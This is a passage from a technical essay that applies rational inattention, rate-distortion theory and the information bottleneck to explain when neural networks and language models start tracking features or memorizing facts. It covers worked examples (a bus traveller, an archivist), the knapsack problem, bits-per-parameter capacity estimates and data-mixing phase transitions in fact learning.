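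The solution often sets some of the $p_i$ to zero, so the decision-maker acts as though those actions did not exist. Researchers who study choice call the remaining actions a consideration set, and they used to assume such sets as a separate fact about human psychology. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, showed that they follow from rational inattention. Define the score of an action as the average over states of $e^{v_i(s)/\lambda} / \sum_j p_j e^{v_j(s)/\lambda}$. At the optimum, every action in use has a score of exactly 1 and every unused action has a score of at most 1. In simple problems one can judge each action separately, but in richer ones one can only identify the set as a whole. The set depends on prior beliefs as well as payoffs.

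The bus example shows why options can't always be judged separately. Suppose the train is worth 0.75 and the price of information is 0.4 per nat. If the red bus and the train are the only options, the formula above implies that the traveller takes the red bus on about 1.5% of trips. Adding the blue bus raises that figure to 50%, and the traveller stops taking the train. With only a red bus, a traveller who gets bad news about it takes the train instead. When both buses are available, good or bad news about the red bus points to a fast bus, so the same information is worth much more. Matějka and McKay prove more generally that adding an option can make an existing one more popular. That can't happen in the usual models, which add random noise to the value of each option and assume people pick the highest.

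A feature that matters only for options outside the consideration set gets no attention, even if it is easy to observe. A change in the set can therefore change which features the system tracks.

A price on information also reduces the number of different answers a system gives. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the task is to name a number close to it, with a loss equal to the squared error. The answers would vary continuously with the state if information were free, but at any positive price the optimal strategy uses only finitely many. Matějka and Sims (2011) proved this in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems* for any bounded state and a wide class of smooth payoffs that fall as the error grows. The proof relies on every answer in use having a score of 1. The score is such a smooth (analytic) function of the answer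 that if it equalled 1 at infinitely many points in a bounded interval, it would equal 1 everywhere. But answers far from every possible state score lower, so only finitely many can be in use.

The answers can change continuously even though the number of answers can only change in whole steps. In this example, 0.5 is the only answer at any price above 1/6 per nat. Just below that price there are two answers, one slightly above 0.5 and one slightly below, and they move apart as the price falls.

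Sims and Matějka were originally interested in shop prices, which often stay fixed for weeks, change, and then return to exactly the old value. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, found similar behaviour in a model of an investor dividing money between assets. An observer might conclude that the investor has to pay to change the portfolio, when the actual constraint is limited attention.

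There are exceptions. If the state is normally distributed and the loss is the squared error, the answers vary continuously once the decision-maker acquires any information, which happens only when the price per nat is below twice the variance. With a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite, some information is worth acquiring at any price, because even a signal that only places the state in a very wide interval makes an infinite expected loss finite.

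### Features that enter one at a time

The normal case is also the standard example of capacity growing without an abrupt switch. Suppose a system tracks three independent, normally distributed features with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. With $r$ bits about a feature of variance $\sigma^2$, the lowest achievable error is $\sigma^2 2^{-2r}$. Each further bit cuts that feature's error to a quarter, so a small amount of added information always reduces the loss most when it is about the feature with the largest remaining error.

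The system therefore gives all its capacity at first to the feature with variance 4. After 1 bit, that feature's error has fallen to 1, the same as the error of the next feature, which has received no capacity so far. The system then divides new capacity equally between the two. Another 2 bits bring both errors down to 0.25, and the third feature starts to receive capacity at this point, after 3 bits in total.

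| Total capacity (bits) | Bits on variance 4 | Bits on variance 1 | Bits on variance 0.25 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

Information theorists call this reverse water-filling. The variances are like posts of different heights standing in water, and the water level $D$ is the largest error the system leaves in any feature. A feature with variance $\sigma^2$ gets $\max(0, \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma^2/D))$ bits. As capacity grows, $D$ falls, and a feature gets attention once $D$ drops below its variance.

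As capacity grows, each feature's precision stays at zero until the feature enters, then rises steadily without a jump. The number of bits the feature receives has a kink at that point, but the total error doesn't, because its slope depends only on $D$, which changes continuously. The system never takes bits away from a feature that it already tracks. A system with 1.1 bits tracks one more feature than a system with 0.9 bits, but it has only 0.05 bits about that feature, which a probe could easily miss.

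Putting a price on attention produces the same sequence. By Matějka and Sims's threshold, the system starts tracking the three features as the price per nat falls below 8, 2 and 0.5 respectively. The marginal value of information about a normally distributed feature is positive from the start here, not zero as in the Radner–Stiglitz theorem.

This picture depends on the features being independent. When normally distributed features are correlated, the same procedure applies to their principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the features. At a threshold, the system may then start tracking a blend of features that people would name separately. The picture also depends on each feature having its own answer and its own loss, so that the system never has to choose which feature to use.

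### A price at which everything changes

The traveller does have to choose, since nobody can take the bus and the train at once. Let the train again pay 0.75, with both buses available. Since the two buses are equally likely to be fast, the traveller uses them equally often. If $q$ is the share of trips by bus, the objective is

$$\lambda \ln\left[(1-q)\,e^{0.75/\lambda} + q\,\frac{1+e^{1/\lambda}}{2}\right].$$

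The expression in brackets is a straight line in $q$, so the best $q$ is either 0 or 1, except at the one price where every $q$ is equally good. After paying for information, going by bus has a net value of

$$\lambda \ln\frac{1+e^{1/\lambda}}{2},$$

which rises above 0.75 when the price falls below about 0.410 per nat.

| Price per nat | Net value of bus | Net value of train | Best choice | Information used (bits) | Chance of catching the fast bus |
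|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.717 | 0.75 | train | 0 | – |
| 0.42 | 0.746 | 0.75 | train | 0 | – |
| 0.40 | 0.754 | 0.75 | bus | 0.61 | 92% |
| 0.30 | 0.803 | 0.75 | bus | 0.78 | 97% |

At the threshold, information use jumps from 0 to about 0.60 bits, and the traveller goes from knowing nothing about the buses to picking the right one 92% of the time. The net payoff is 0.75 both before and after the jump, because the 0.17 gain in average payoff equals the cost of the information.

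The traveller only starts tracking something at this price and doesn't give anything up. But the same calculation can make a system swap one feature for another. Suppose the archivist has time for only one job per letter. Dating a letter pays a fee of 0.9, plus 1 for a correct answer. Checking for forgery pays 2 for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Half of the letters are forged and half date from before 1900, with no connection between the two. The net value of each job is

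$$0.9 + \lambda \ln\frac{1+e^{1/\lambda}}{2} \quad \text{for dating}, \qquad \lambda \ln\frac{1+e^{2/\lambda}}{2} \quad \text{for forgery}.$$

The two jobs give the same net payoff, 1.57, at a price of about 0.66 per nat. Slightly above that price, the archivist dates every letter with 82% accuracy and learns nothing about forgery. Slightly below it, the archivist detects forgery with 95% accuracy and learns nothing about dates. As the price falls past this point, information use jumps from 0.32 to 0.73 bits. The switch happens even though this archivist, unlike the one in the earlier examples, can choose any signal and divide attention unevenly across letters. It happens because choosing one job makes the other job's feature irrelevant.

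The jump might be an artefact of measuring information by entropy, and economists have good reason to doubt that this measure describes people well. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026) point out in *Modeling information acquisition* that entropy treats two states as equally easy to tell apart whether they are nearly identical or completely different. It therefore predicts sharp changes in behaviour between neighbouring states, where we would expect smooth ones. Subjects in perception experiments also often respond less to rewards than it predicts. Bloedel and colleagues propose a broader family of measures that can correct both problems.

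Those criticisms concern how behaviour varies with the state or the reward, and the traveller's jump as the price falls doesn't depend on measuring information by entropy. Suppose information costs $k$ times the squared distance between the traveller's belief and 0.5. When $k$ falls below 1, the traveller goes straight from taking the train to finding out for certain which bus is fast. The choice of measure does affect the size of the jump, which is larger here than with entropy.

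### The same switch under a budget

Now suppose the traveller pays nothing for information but can use only 0.3 bits per trip on average. The best plan is to take the train on about half of the days without checking anything, and to check the buses carefully on the others. The average payoff is 0.835. With a larger budget, the traveller takes the bus more often but is still right 92% of the time on those days, until the budget reaches 0.60 bits and the train drops out. Over this whole range, the payoff is a straight line,

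$$0.75 + 0.284 \times \text{bits}.$$

The slope of 0.284 per bit is the threshold price of 0.410 per nat in different units. The range between 0 and 0.60 bits is the straight stretch that Whitmeyer noted for decisions with three actions, so a falling price skips it, while a growing budget passes through all of it. The archivist with two jobs behaves similarly. As the budget grows from 0.32 to 0.73 bits, letters move steadily from dating to checking for forgery.

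Sims's 2003 model used a fixed capacity rather than a price. Within a single problem, the two often lead to the same behaviour, because a binding capacity limit has the same effect as a price equal to the value of a little more capacity. Matějka and McKay stress that they differ across problems. A decision-maker who faces a price can take in more information when the stakes go up, while one with a fixed capacity still has the same limit.

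Widening a neural network is more like raising a budget, and weakening a complexity penalty during training is more like lowering a price. The analogy is loose, since width doesn't directly limit mutual information. If it holds, extra width should cause gradual change as long as the network can mix two schemes, using each for some of its inputs. The traveller's straight line also depends on mixing. If every trip had to come with the same kind of hint, equally accurate whichever bus was fast, a budget below 0.19 bits would be useless. At 0.19 bits, the hint would be 75% accurate, and the traveller would switch from always taking the train to always taking a bus.

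Engineers found the same phenomenon decades ago in rate–distortion theory, Claude Shannon's theory of compression that discards some detail. The rate is the mutual information between the original and the compressed version, and the distortion is the average error. At each point on the curve of rate against distortion, the best compression follows an exponential rule, $p(\hat{x} \mid x) \propto p(\hat{x})\, e^{-\beta d(x,\hat{x})}$, where $\hat{x}$ is the compressed version of $x$, $d$ is the error and $-\beta$ is the slope of the curve (reviewed in Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999, *The information bottleneck method*). This is the formula for the traveller's choices, with distortion as lost payoff and $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$.

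*Root Tracking for Rate-Distortion* (Agmon, 2022) studies how the best compression changes with $\beta$. At some values of $\beta$, an output fades gradually to zero, as a feature does in reverse water-filling when capacity falls. At others, the support (the set of outputs in use) switches between two sets, neither of which contains the other. Agmon's example of a switch comes from Toby Berger's 1971 textbook, and one can restate it as a trip where the red bus is the fast one on six days in ten and the train has a payoff of 0.7. At prices above about 1.10 per nat, the traveller always takes the train. Between 1.10 and 0.56, the traveller takes either the train or the red bus, but never the blue bus. Below 0.56, the traveller always takes a bus, red or blue. The red bus comes in gradually at 1.10, but at 0.56 the blue bus replaces the train all at once, and information use jumps from about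 0.09 to 0.38 bits.

Agmon proves that when the optimal scheme jumps at some price, the jump always corresponds to a continuous path under a budget. Suppose two different schemes are both optimal at the same price. A mixture of them has the average of their distortions and at most the average of their rates, so it must be optimal too. The optimal schemes at any one price therefore form a connected set, and if their rates differ, the curve of rate against distortion contains a straight segment. In Berger's example, the segment runs from a distortion of about 0.14 to about 0.25. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *A Communication Optimal Transport Approach to the Computation of Rate Distortion Functions*, could compute points along it directly by fixing the distortion. The standard algorithm fixes the slope instead, so it can't trace the segment accurately, because the slope is the same all along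 it.

That standard algorithm, known as Blahut–Arimoto, also shows how a system that improves step by step can miss a switch. It starts from a guess about how often each output appears, applies the exponential rule, recalculates the frequencies and repeats. Because the rule multiplies by the old frequency, an output that starts at zero stays at zero. Agmon followed the solution from low prices to high ones, using each result as the starting point for the next. Both the standard method and Agmon's own algorithm kept the two-bus solution past the switch, where it was no longer the best. Restarting at every price with all frequencies above zero finds the best solution, but it takes many more steps near the switch. Neural networks train by a different procedure, so the parallel is only suggestive, but they too may not adopt a new scheme at the point where the theory predicts it becomes better.

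### When does a new class become worth learning?

Rational inattention needs a list of payoffs, and rate–distortion theory needs a measure of error. Often neither is available. Tishby and colleagues proposed defining relevance by a second variable instead. For a recording of speech, that variable might be the transcript, which makes the words relevant, or the speaker's name, which makes the voice relevant. With $X$ as the input, $Y$ as the relevant variable and $Z$ as the compressed representation, the information bottleneck method minimises

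$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z).$$

Here the objective adds $\beta$ for each unit of information the representation $Z$ contains about $Y$ and subtracts 1 for each unit about $X$. The solution has the same exponential form as before, but the error is now the difference between what an input implies about $Y$ and what its representation implies. Inputs that imply similar things about $Y$ therefore get similar representations. Since $Z$ can't contain more information about $Y$ than about $X$, the best representation contains no information when $\beta$ is below 1.

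As $\beta$ rises, the representation starts to distinguish more classes of input. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, derived a formula for when this happens. They look for the value of $\beta$ at which the current best representation stops being a minimum, so that some small change to it would reduce the objective. Under mild conditions, that value satisfies

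$$\beta = \frac{1}{\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the strongest correlation, linear or not, that remains between the input and the label once one knows the current representation. For example, suppose the input has two equally likely values and the label agrees with it 90% of the time. Then $\rho = 0.8$, and learning begins at $\beta \approx 1.56$. If they agree only 70% of the time, $\rho = 0.4$ and learning begins at 6.25. The formula therefore predicts that a system learns clear distinctions before noisy ones, each time adding the strongest remaining relationship to what it has already learned. They conjecture that a problem with $n$ classes has at most $n-1$ such transitions.

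They tested the formula on three kinds of data. In a small artificial problem with three inputs and three labels, the two predicted transitions matched the observed ones exactly. They then took four classes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and corrupted each class's labels by a different amount. The formula predicted three transitions. The first two closely matched the points at which separately trained networks began to recognise two of the digits, but the networks learned the noisiest digit earlier than predicted. The networks learned the four digits in order of increasing label noise.

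The third test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 20% of the labels corrupted. As $\beta$ rose, both kinds of information changed slope abruptly at several points, and accuracy jumped. The method predicted nine transitions, the maximum under Wu and Fischer's conjecture. It identified the start of learning and most of the obvious early transitions, but seems to have missed some later ones. Wu and Fischer suggest that the networks minimise only an approximation to the true objective, which might explain the misses on both image sets. The test is weaker than the count of nine suggests, because the researchers picked out the observed transitions by eye and each value of $\beta$ had its own randomly initialised network, so some of the apparent jumps could be differences between seeds.

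The transitions in this formula resemble reverse water-filling, since the system adds distinctions and drops none. But the formula only tests whether a small change to the current representation would help. Agmon (2023), in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*, argues that such tests can falsely indicate transitions, because some changes to the representation leave the objective exactly the same for unrelated reasons. The tests also don't distinguish continuous transitions from discontinuous ones, and the information bottleneck has both. Agmon explains the known discontinuous examples as support switching. Continuous transitions are more common in practice.

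Researchers also disagree about whether a budget smooths out these discontinuous transitions as it did for the traveller. The answer depends on the relevance–compression curve, which gives the least information about $X$ that a representation needs to hold a given amount about $Y$. Parker, Gedeon and Dimitrov (2022), in *The Lack of Convexity of the Relevance-Compression Function*, argue that the curve can bend both ways. In their numerical example, a new solution branches off at $\beta \approx 1.0387$ and first runs towards lower values of $\beta$, then turns round at about 1.0375. The solutions before the turn are the best ones for certain fixed amounts of information, but they aren't the best at any price. A system with a fixed requirement would pass through them as the requirement rose, while a system facing a price would jump over them.

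Whitmeyer's coin toss is an argument for the other side. If the toss decides which of two representations to use for each input, and the system records the outcome, the combination contains exactly the average of their information about $X$ and about $Y$. The curve therefore can't rise above the straight line between any two of its points, and the system can always move gradually along that line as its budget changes.

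Both arguments can be right, because recording the coin toss requires additional codewords (distinct values of $Z$), and Parker and colleagues fix the number of codewords in advance. Their numerical example also uses a related objective, based on conditional entropy, rather than the information bottleneck. A cap on codewords can prevent a system from mixing two schemes even when it has enough bits of mutual information for the mixture. The curve can therefore bend the wrong way only when the number of codewords is capped.

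## Can a limited budget make a model learn facts all at once?

The traveller and the archivist could respond gradually to a growing budget because they could divide it as finely as they liked, checking a few more trips or letters each time. Some features can't be divided this way; half of a procedure for long division, for example, gives no right answers. When a system must track each feature entirely or not at all, adding capacity may cause it to drop a feature it had been tracking, even though the value of every feature is unchanged.

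### Features that come whole

Suppose features A, B and C take up 1, 2 and 3 units of capacity and are worth 6, 10 and 12, and that a partly stored feature is worth nothing. The table shows the best set of features for each budget. Its last two columns show what would happen if storing a fraction of a feature gave the same fraction of its worth.

| Budget | Best whole features | Worth | Best plan with parts | Worth |
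|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | A | 6 |
| 2 | B | 10 | A, half of B | 11 |
| 3 | A, B | 16 | A, B | 16 |
| 4 | A, C | 18 | A, B, a third of C | 20 |
| 5 | B, C | 22 | A, B, two thirds of C | 24 |
| 6 | A, B, C | 28 | A, B, C | 28 |

A is worth the most per unit, but as the budget grows, the system drops it at budgets of 2 and 5 because the freed unit makes room for something bigger. B disappears at 4 and returns at 5. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem.

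If features are divisible, the system takes them in order of worth per unit, which is 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, and includes only as much of the last one as fits. A larger budget extends the same list, so the system never drops a feature.

The two totals are always close. Dropping the one feature that the best divisible plan holds only in part leaves a set of whole features that fits the budget and falls short of the divisible plan by less than that feature's worth. The best whole set is at least as good. With a thousand features of equal worth, the shortfall is therefore under 0.1% of the combined worth of all the features at every budget. A plot of the total against the budget would look smooth, even if whole features were entering and leaving the set.

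The same bound limits how much can enter and leave the set of tracked features. At a budget of 5, the marginal feature is C, which sets the marginal rate at 4 per unit. Leaving out A, which earns 6, loses 2, the whole shortfall of 22 against 24. In general, the system loses value by leaving out features that earn more than the marginal rate and by keeping features that earn less. These losses can't total more than the shortfall, so they always come to less than the value of one feature. When features are many and small, large-scale swapping is possible only among those that earn close to the marginal rate.

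Dropping features also requires a hard limit on capacity. If the system instead incurred a penalty for each unit of capacity it used, it would keep every feature whose benefit exceeded the penalty for the capacity it needs, and lowering the penalty per unit would only add features.

### Is a network's size a budget?

The knapsack describes a network only if the network's size limits how much it can store. Researchers check this with random facts, such as the birthplaces of invented people, because a network can't work these out from anything else and has to store each one.

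Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store up to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even after each parameter is rounded to 8 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters can therefore hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. This assumes each fact appears about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, capacity falls to 1 bit per parameter. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, also found that capacity grows linearly with the number of parameters, using facts from Wikidata, a public database. A line fitted to their small models extrapolated well to a model eight times larger.

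In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memory as compression. They trained models on random strings and calculated how many bits the trained model saved in encoding them. As they added strings, the saving grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised this limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra parameters that developers add to finished models. For one of the models tested, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives a lower bound of 2 bits per adapter parameter.

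The newest estimate seems at first to break the pattern. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise every fact in a set (transformers underlie most language models). For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so they describe capacity as growing exponentially with width.

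But the network's embedding table stores one vector per word, including one for each person or place in these facts, so the table grew along with the facts. At the largest size, it held 99% of all parameters. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets of facts. They also varied the vocabulary while holding the number of facts at 9,216. A width of 6 was enough for 9,216 entities and one kind of relation, while 96 entities and 96 relations required a width of 45. These are about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, respectively, so the total parameter count predicts capacity far more consistently than width does.

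All of these figures lie between roughly 2 and 4 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relationship to estimate a model's size from its factual knowledge.

### Where the analogy with economics is weak

Size does limit storage, but training might not make the best use of a limited budget, as an economist's decision-maker does. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, as earlier researchers had, the number of parameters needed outside the embedding table grew faster than the number of facts. The models also gained nothing from regularities, such as the fact that if Ann is Bob's sibling then Bob is Ann's. With more thorough tuning, the same architecture used those regularities and needed much less width.

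In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured memorization was zero on several models for the largest sets of random sequences, but not for smaller ones. The adapter was learning the overall statistics of the sequences but hadn't learned any single sequence well enough for it to count as memorized within 16,000 steps. A short training run and an all-or-nothing measure can therefore each produce what looks like a threshold.

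Unused capacity doesn't ensure learning either. *Position* (2026), which argues for more study of training dynamics, cites evidence that language models absorb text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. One suggested reason is that a model very early in training lacks the internal structure to encode a passage.

A second weakness is that the two budgets limit different things. The archivist's budget limits how much information about *this letter* reaches the decision, while bits per parameter measure how much information about *the training data* remains in the network. A model could have room for many facts and still pass on little of what it reads, or the reverse. A larger network also does more computation, so it may be able to use a feature that a smaller one could store but not use.

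Finally, training favors features that reduce loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text. A feature's value therefore depends on how often it helps and by how much. A date that appears once in a billion words is worth almost nothing in training, even if it decides a historian's argument.

Unlike the archivist, who ignored weak opinions because a little information brought no gain, a language model also benefits from partial information. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct continuation, so each bit of information about an answer, from the first to the last, reduces the loss by one bit whenever the answer comes up. But if answers are marked only right or wrong, a little information can again bring no gain. A model may raise the probability of the right birthplace from 0.5% to 20% and still name another city.

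### Biographies in a stream of web text

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested the budget idea directly in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and wrote these facts out in varied sentences. They mixed these biographies into a large collection of web text and trained Pythia models on the mixture from scratch. The mixing ratio $r$ is the biographies' share of the training text. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it continued with exactly the right answer. Random guessing is right 0.44% of the time.

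The first experiment trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn partly from 320,000 biographies of invented people. The smaller models learned almost nothing about these people at any mixing ratio (the biographies' share of the training data) from 0.1 to 0.4. Above a certain model size, accuracy rose quickly to over 60%. That size was smaller when the mixture contained more biographies.

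They then held the size at 70 million parameters and varied the mixture, with three seeds for each ratio.

| Mixing ratio | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 0.30 | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 0.35 | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 0.40 | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 0.45 | 58.1% | 3.1 |

A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies did no better than guessing when the ratio was 0.3, but reached about 80% accuracy at 0.4. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, although they trained these only briefly and on at most 20,000 biographies.

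A 70-million-parameter model trained at a ratio $r$ of 0.2 was still close to guessing after 512 billion tokens, 16 times the length of the original run. It had seen each biography about 3,000 times, three times as often as Allen-Zhu and Li needed to reach 2 bits per parameter. A 410-million-parameter model trained four times longer did no better. At the ratios where learning did occur, the training time needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to $1/r$ as $r$ fell to about 0.4, and below that it grew much faster, at least exponentially.

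The 70-million-parameter model stored practically none of the 320,000 biographies after 3,000 exposures to each, although all of them would have fit in roughly a tenth of its capacity. Gu and colleagues drew the five attributes from ranges that imply about 45.6 bits per person, or 14.6 million bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, the model can store about 140 million bits.

Gu and colleagues saw the same transitions in the loss on unseen biography text, which reflects partial knowledge, so the scoring did not cause them. The pattern also held across batch sizes, learning rates and learning-rate schedules. The sweep over model sizes is weaker evidence because it has few sizes and no repeated seeds.

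The effect also occurs when models learn a procedure rather than rote facts. In a collection of mathematical web pages, Gu and colleagues replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Models trained on a mixture of these pages and general web text showed the same thresholds in model size and mixing ratio. In a typical run, the model saw under 5% of the possible problems and could solve 60% of new ones, so it had learned a procedure. They repeated the experiment with finding the largest of 30 numbers, for which there are $10^{60}$ possible lists. A 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples.

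### Why the facts have to wait

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by comparing how much one more bit of capacity would reduce the loss on each part of the data. They assume that training makes the best use of a capacity of $M$ bits. Let $F(m)$ be the lowest loss achievable on web text with $m$ bits. Every fact appears within the biographies with the same probability $p$, and the facts together contain $H$ bits.

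A bit spent on biographies reduces the combined loss by $rp$, and goes on doing so until the model has stored every fact. A bit spent on web text reduces it by $(1-r)(-F'(m))$. That amount is large at first, when the model is learning common words and grammar, and it shrinks as $m$ grows. As long as even the last bit spent on web text earns more than $rp$, the best model spends nothing on biographies. The two are equal at a capacity $M_0$, where

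$$-F'(M_0) = \frac{r}{1-r}\,p.$$

Past $M_0$, another bit on web text would earn less than $rp$, so every new bit goes to the facts until they run out.

| Capacity | Bits on web text | Bits on facts |
|---|---|---|
| up to $M_0$ | $M$ | 0 |
| $M_0$ to $M_0 + H$ | $M_0$ | $M - M_0$ |
| above $M_0 + H$ | $M - H$ | $H$ |

Theorem 4.3 covers the first and last rows, where the model has learned none of the facts at $M_0$ and all of them at $M_0 + H$. The middle row follows if the value of web text falls strictly. Gu and colleagues write that the best allocation "can change discontinuously" with model size, but under the theorem the model learns the facts gradually, over a range of sizes equal to their total entropy. The loss on biographies falls linearly across this range, with a kink at each end. The combined loss has no kinks, because the two kinds of text are worth the same per bit at both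 ends.

The ramp looks like a jump because of how people plot model sizes. For 320,000 biographies, the ramp is 14.6 million bits wide, or about 7.3 million parameters. If it starts at 70 million parameters, it ends at about 77 million, and the next Pythia size that Gu and colleagues list is 160 million. On a logarithmic axis, the same ramp looks steeper when it starts at a larger model size, because adding 7.3 million parameters would double a model with 7.3 million but enlarge one with 730 million by only 1%. Choosing model sizes closer together would reveal the ramp.

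Under the theorem, a model also loses no knowledge as its size grows. Its knowledge of web text stops improving during the ramp, then starts improving again from the same level. At a fixed size, however, raising the share of biographies in the training mixture does take capacity away from web text.

The theorem concerns only expected loss and average information, so it would also allow training to produce a model that learns the facts about everybody in half the runs and about nobody in the other half. The results from three seeds count against that. At a ratio of 0.4, where accuracy averaged 40%, a mixture of complete successes and complete failures would have a standard deviation of around 50 points. The measured standard deviation was 3 points, which indicates that each network had learned some of the facts.

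The same results show a more gradual change than the theory predicts. Assuming a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, a 70-million-parameter model should go from learning no facts to learning all of them as the proportion of biographies to web text rises by roughly 15%. Between ratios of 0.25 and 0.45, that proportion rises by 145%, but accuracy reaches only 58%. Unfinished training explains part of the difference, since the model at a ratio of 0.3 passed 40% accuracy when trained for longer.

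The predicted ramp is narrower for a larger model, and so was the measured one. Gu and colleagues trained 410-million-parameter models at a ratio of 0.2 on random subsets of the 1.28 million biographies, so that each person in a smaller subset appeared more often. Accuracy was 0.4% on the full set, 1.2% with 800,000 people, and 39.8% with 720,000. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from an 11% rise in how often each biography appeared. The last two models had almost the same loss on web text, 2.688 and 2.687, which did not reflect the hundreds of thousands of facts that only the second could recall.

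Removing training data can therefore increase how many facts a model learns. Gu and colleagues also tried adding compact versions of real Wikipedia biographies, such as just a name, birth date and occupation, which restate each fact in fewer words. When they added compact text equal to 30% of the original text, a model learned 20 times as many facts from the same training budget.

### How rare can a fact be?

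The argument applies to single facts as well. If the loss on web text falls as a power of model size, $F(M) = C + AM^{-\alpha}$, then the value of the last bit falls as $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A fact is worth storing when its frequency in the whole training mixture exceeds a threshold that scales in the same way:

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups and made some groups far more common than others. For each model size, they checked the groups from most to least common and recorded the threshold frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80%. This threshold fell as model size increased, following a straight line on logarithmic axes with an exponent of 1.152. The predicted exponent was 1.283, based on an $\alpha$ of 0.283 from the loss on web text.

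The prediction comes from a separate measurement, so the agreement is more impressive than a good fit would be. Doubling a model's size lowers the threshold to 41% of its former value with the predicted exponent and to 45% with the measured one. If a model can only just learn facts that appear 100 times per billion tokens, a model twice as large needs them to appear about 41 to 45 times.

Web text contains facts of every frequency, so there is no single size at which a model suddenly learns them all. Each group of equally common facts is learned over its own range of model sizes, and the total can rise smoothly. Gu and colleagues make this point about mixed datasets like Wikipedia. They instead looked for individual thresholds in published models, using quiz questions and estimating each fact's frequency from views of the related Wikipedia page. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families,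 the popularity a fact needed generally fell as a power of model size, though at different rates. The relationship is loose enough that extrapolating it to GPT-4 gave an estimate of 514 billion parameters with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

Measurements of overall recall are consistent with many small, gradual gains. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), recall of six kinds of facts rose with model size in every model family tested. In the Pythia family, it rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that when developers train a finished model further on new data, the share of that data it memorises also grows smoothly, as a power of model size with an exponent below one.

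Recall of a uniform set of facts can appear to jump as a network grows. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a network with 1,930 parameters recalled 8.2% of a list of capital cities, and one with 6,220 recalled them all. The paper describes this as a clear capacity threshold, but the second network is more than three times as large, so recall could also have risen gradually between the two sizes.

### Other explanations and later tests

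A threshold that falls with size doesn't prove that training allocates capacity by marginal value. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether they were real. In the 16 models used for the main fit, recall quality followed a smooth S-shaped curve in the logarithms of model size and topic frequency, which together explained 60% of the variation.

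Smith and colleagues' explanation is that a network stores more facts than it has dimensions, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. A common fact leaves a strong signal, a larger network has less background noise, and the model recalls facts whose signal stands out from that noise. This account also predicts that the threshold frequency is a power of model size, but it doesn't require facts and web text to compete for capacity. With their simplest reference values, the exponent would be 0.5, far from the 1.152 that Gu and colleagues measured, but those values are adjustable. Gu and colleagues' theory makes a prediction that is easier to prove wrong, and it comes close to the measured exponent.

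Frequency isn't a strict cutoff for individual facts on either account. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model learned and forgot over intervals of 20,000 training steps. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in an interval and learned 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer.

Competition for capacity helps predict the loss on ordinary data mixtures. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) assumes that domains such as code and mathematics share their most common skills but have separate rare ones, which compete for room in the model. Its formula fitted measured losses better than earlier formulas while using fewer adjustable numbers, and when fitted on small models, it identified good mixtures for larger ones. Skills within each domain vary widely in frequency, so in this theory added capacity lets a model learn slightly rarer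 skills in every domain, without sudden transitions.

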